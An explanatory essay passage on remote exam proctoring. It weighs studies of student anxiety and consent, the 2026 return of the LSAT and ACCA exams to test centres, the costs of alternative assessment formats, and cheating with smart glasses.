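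Proctorio disputes that webcams cause anxiety. Its *Proctoring decisions can’t be made in a vacuum* cites a 2018 study of 3,983 webcam-proctored exams, which found signs of stress in students with high test anxiety but no evidence that the webcam caused it. If every exam in the study had a webcam, as this description suggests, there were no exams without one for comparison, so the study couldn't have shown whether the webcam caused stress.

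Some worries are specific to remote proctors. In *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025), slow test takers feared that the proctor would judge them, and a few students worried that proctors would gossip about them. One test taker described a proctor as "someone you never see or talk to". In an exam hall, students can see the invigilator, who can reassure them with a smile if they are nervous.

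Together, the studies indicate that proctoring probably makes some students more anxious. They don't show that it lowers the average score except by preventing cheating, and the evidence that it lowers anxious students' marks is suggestive but inconsistent. None measured the effect of gaze flags separately. Woldeab and Brothen (2026), in *Students’ Experiences with Online Proctoring*, call the research fragmented and note that it lacks a standard way to measure students' experience.

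### Consent when refusal costs a grade

A student who accepts monitoring shows only that she prefers it to the consequences of refusing. When refusing means failing a required course or waiting six months for a law licence, nearly everyone accepts, including people who hate being filmed.

The experiment by Scherrer and colleagues suggests what happens when $r$ is close to zero. About a third of the participants refused to be recorded and still took the intelligence test. People may be more willing to be filmed for a qualification they want, but it would be surprising if hardly anyone objected to a camera in a university exam when so many did in a research study.

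Both surveys recruited only people who had taken a proctored exam, so the results can't show how many people refused. A student who dropped a course to avoid the webcam, for example, would not be counted.

In most cases, whoever required proctoring could have offered a choice. Of the students in the 2020 survey who had to use proctoring, 70 percent said their instructor required it, 23 percent named their university, and 7 percent were taking a standardised test. An instructor can let one student take the exam in an office instead, but a candidate for a professional licence usually has only one exam board and can't negotiate with it.

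To consent, students also need some idea of what they are agreeing to. One student told Balash and colleagues that because the school required the software, it was "a safe place to share information". People usually judge whether something is safe before agreeing to it, but this student inferred safety from the requirement. That inference assumes the university checked the product carefully, which universities have often failed to do.

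Hutchinson and colleagues write that participants who knew more about the monitoring methods were less likely to prefer online exams. But their printed odds ratio is 8.2, which would ordinarily mean that these participants were more likely to prefer them, so the result is hard to rely on as evidence that people who understand the monitoring accept it less.

For consent to mean much, students should hear about the monitoring before enrolling, have another way to take the same exam, and be able to choose that alternative without arousing suspicion. The pharmacy college came fairly close to offering such an alternative, even in the spring of 2020. Its students could take the exam on campus at a safe distance from one another, and those without a suitable device could borrow one.

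### The LSAT and ACCA return to test centres

Two large exam bodies have recently withdrawn the remote option from most candidates because of cheating, not because of concerns about privacy or bias.

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) announced in February 2026 that nearly everyone would have to take the LSAT at a test centre from August. The announcement followed a 2025 scandal over cheating services in mainland China. *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (LSAC, 2026) reports that remote candidates made up only 40 percent of test takers but the majority of "score holds", in which LSAC delays a result for security reasons. A remote candidate was therefore at least 1.5 times as likely as an in-person candidate to have a score held. A hold is not a finding of cheating, and LSAC gives the frustrating delays that holds cause as one reason for the move. Most of the few candidates who couldn't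 finish the test because of technical or proctoring problems were also testing remotely.

Candidates can still apply to test at home if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, or if they need an accommodation that a centre can't provide. LSAC's example is a human reader, whose voice would disturb everyone else in the room. Krinsky writes in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that a person watches every remote candidate in real time. Candidates who still test at home are disproportionately disabled, and they now get the closest surveillance.

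LSAC checked addresses from the November 2025 test and found that 99.7 percent of domestic candidates lived within three hours of a centre and 93 percent within one hour. The journey is tolerable for most people, but in a sitting of 25,000 candidates, 1,750 would live more than an hour away, and only about 75 of them would qualify for the distance exception. Kilian, who mentors prospective law students, points out that the rest include people with caring duties or chronic illnesses, and that anyone who needs an exception must produce documents and meet a deadline.

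ACCA, a global accountancy body based in London, made a similar decision a few months earlier. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes its chief executive, Helen Brand, as saying that cheating systems were "outpacing" the available safeguards. One student said candidates photographed the questions and had an AI answer them, according to Semafor's *Accountancy exams go in-person as AI cheating soars* (2025).

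ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* confirms that its scheduled exams moved to centres in March 2026, except in countries without any. Its diploma in sustainability also remains available remotely everywhere, so reports that ACCA has scrapped remote exams slightly overstate the change. The exception for the diploma is hard to reconcile with a belief that remote exams can't be made secure, but it makes sense if ACCA thinks fewer people would cheat for that diploma.

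ACCA's exception depends on the country, not the distance. Students complained that there was one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon or Cornwall, and one student faced a 280-mile round trip (PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*). The LSAT's travel rule would have helped that student only if the journey took more than three hours, because 140 miles each way is within its distance limit. ACCA supports disabled candidates inside its centres and, unlike LSAC, mentions no exception that would let them test at home.

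Neither organisation's explanation gives cheating rates for remote and in-person candidates, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra travel will improve security.

### The alternatives and who pays for them

| Alternative | Monitoring it avoids | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test centre | Room scan, software on one's own computer | Candidates, through travel and time off work |
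| Exam on campus | The same | The university, plus students who live far away |
| Oral exam | Gaze flags, and the room scan if held in person | Teaching staff |
| Project or essay | All of it | Staff, and honest students if others use AI |
| Remote exam without gaze flags or scans | The two most disputed checks | The exam board, if some cheating goes unnoticed |

Testing at a centre shifts part of the cost of security from the exam board to the candidate. LSAC had to find more seats, with a target of over 32,000 for August 2026, but it raised the fee by only $5, from $248 to $253. A candidate who has to take a $30 taxi to the centre pays more for the ride than for the fee increase.

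For a university with students on campus, an ordinary exam hall is the obvious answer. It avoids the room scan and the extension, and the university already has rooms and invigilators. A hall doesn't work for a fully online degree with students in several countries, unless the university rents seats near them.

Oral exams are difficult to cheat in and need no detector, but they take time. At 20 minutes each, 200 students would need about 67 examiner hours, or twice that with a second examiner. ResponseSource's press release *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams* reports that European business schools are turning to oral defences and other live assessment anyway, because AI has made written work an unreliable sign of what a student thinks. The same problem weakens the older advice to replace exams with projects, unless students have to explain their projects afterwards.

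Some university leaders oppose a return to the exam hall. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost argues that in-person exams test students' skills poorly. A regulator had just criticised the sector's assessments as "not fit for purpose". Holding an exam in a hall makes it more likely that the answers are the student's own, but it doesn't fix poorly chosen questions.

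The cheapest change is to keep remote exams but switch off the gaze flags and room scans. In the 2020 survey, students were most comfortable with lockdown browsers and thought them more necessary than eye tracking. The pharmacy college's system shows how much staff time supervision without a vendor might take. Each staff member watched up to 24 students over Zoom, so a three-hour exam for 190 students needed eight people, or 24 hours of staff time plus training. The college asked for a view of the whole workspace first, but the rest of the system would work without this check. Students needed two devices, one for the exam and one for the camera.

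An exam board that drops these checks may miss some notes beside the screen. Nobody has shown that gaze flags or scans prevent much cheating, so it is unclear how much the board would lose, but the checks certainly intrude on test takers. For a low-stakes quiz, dropping them seems an easy choice. For a licence exam with organised cheating, a test centre is a better response than more gaze flags.

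### Remote proctoring continues, and so does cheating in exam halls

The LSAT and ACCA had test centres to return to, but many other organisations don't. Woldeab and Brothen (2026) describe online proctoring as increasingly common in higher education, and companies continue to update their products for universities. In October 2026, Dalrymple argued in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure* that several layers of security can give candidates more choice without making results less trustworthy. He works for PSI, which sells exam delivery, but the LSAT figures support him on one point, since many candidates choose to test at home.

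Exam halls also have security problems. Kilian quotes an executive at the test security company Caveon, who says that cheating rings use hidden cameras to photograph questions in both online and in-person exams. Smart glasses can contain such a camera, and many candidates have a good reason to wear glasses. Japanese police say that in February 2024 an applicant to Waseda University in Tokyo photographed entrance exam questions with smart glasses and asked people on the social network X for the answers.

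Some smart glasses also have a display in the lens. A candidate wearing them could read an answer while facing the exam page, so even a perfect gaze tracker might register nothing unusual. The candidate would no longer need a note taped beside the screen, which gaze monitoring was supposed to catch.

An exam board can't ban glasses, because many candidates need them to read the questions. An invigilator can pick up a pair and check the frame for a camera lens, a charging contact or an unusually thick arm, but a remote proctor can only ask the candidate to hold the glasses up to the webcam, which may not show a lens a few millimetres wide.
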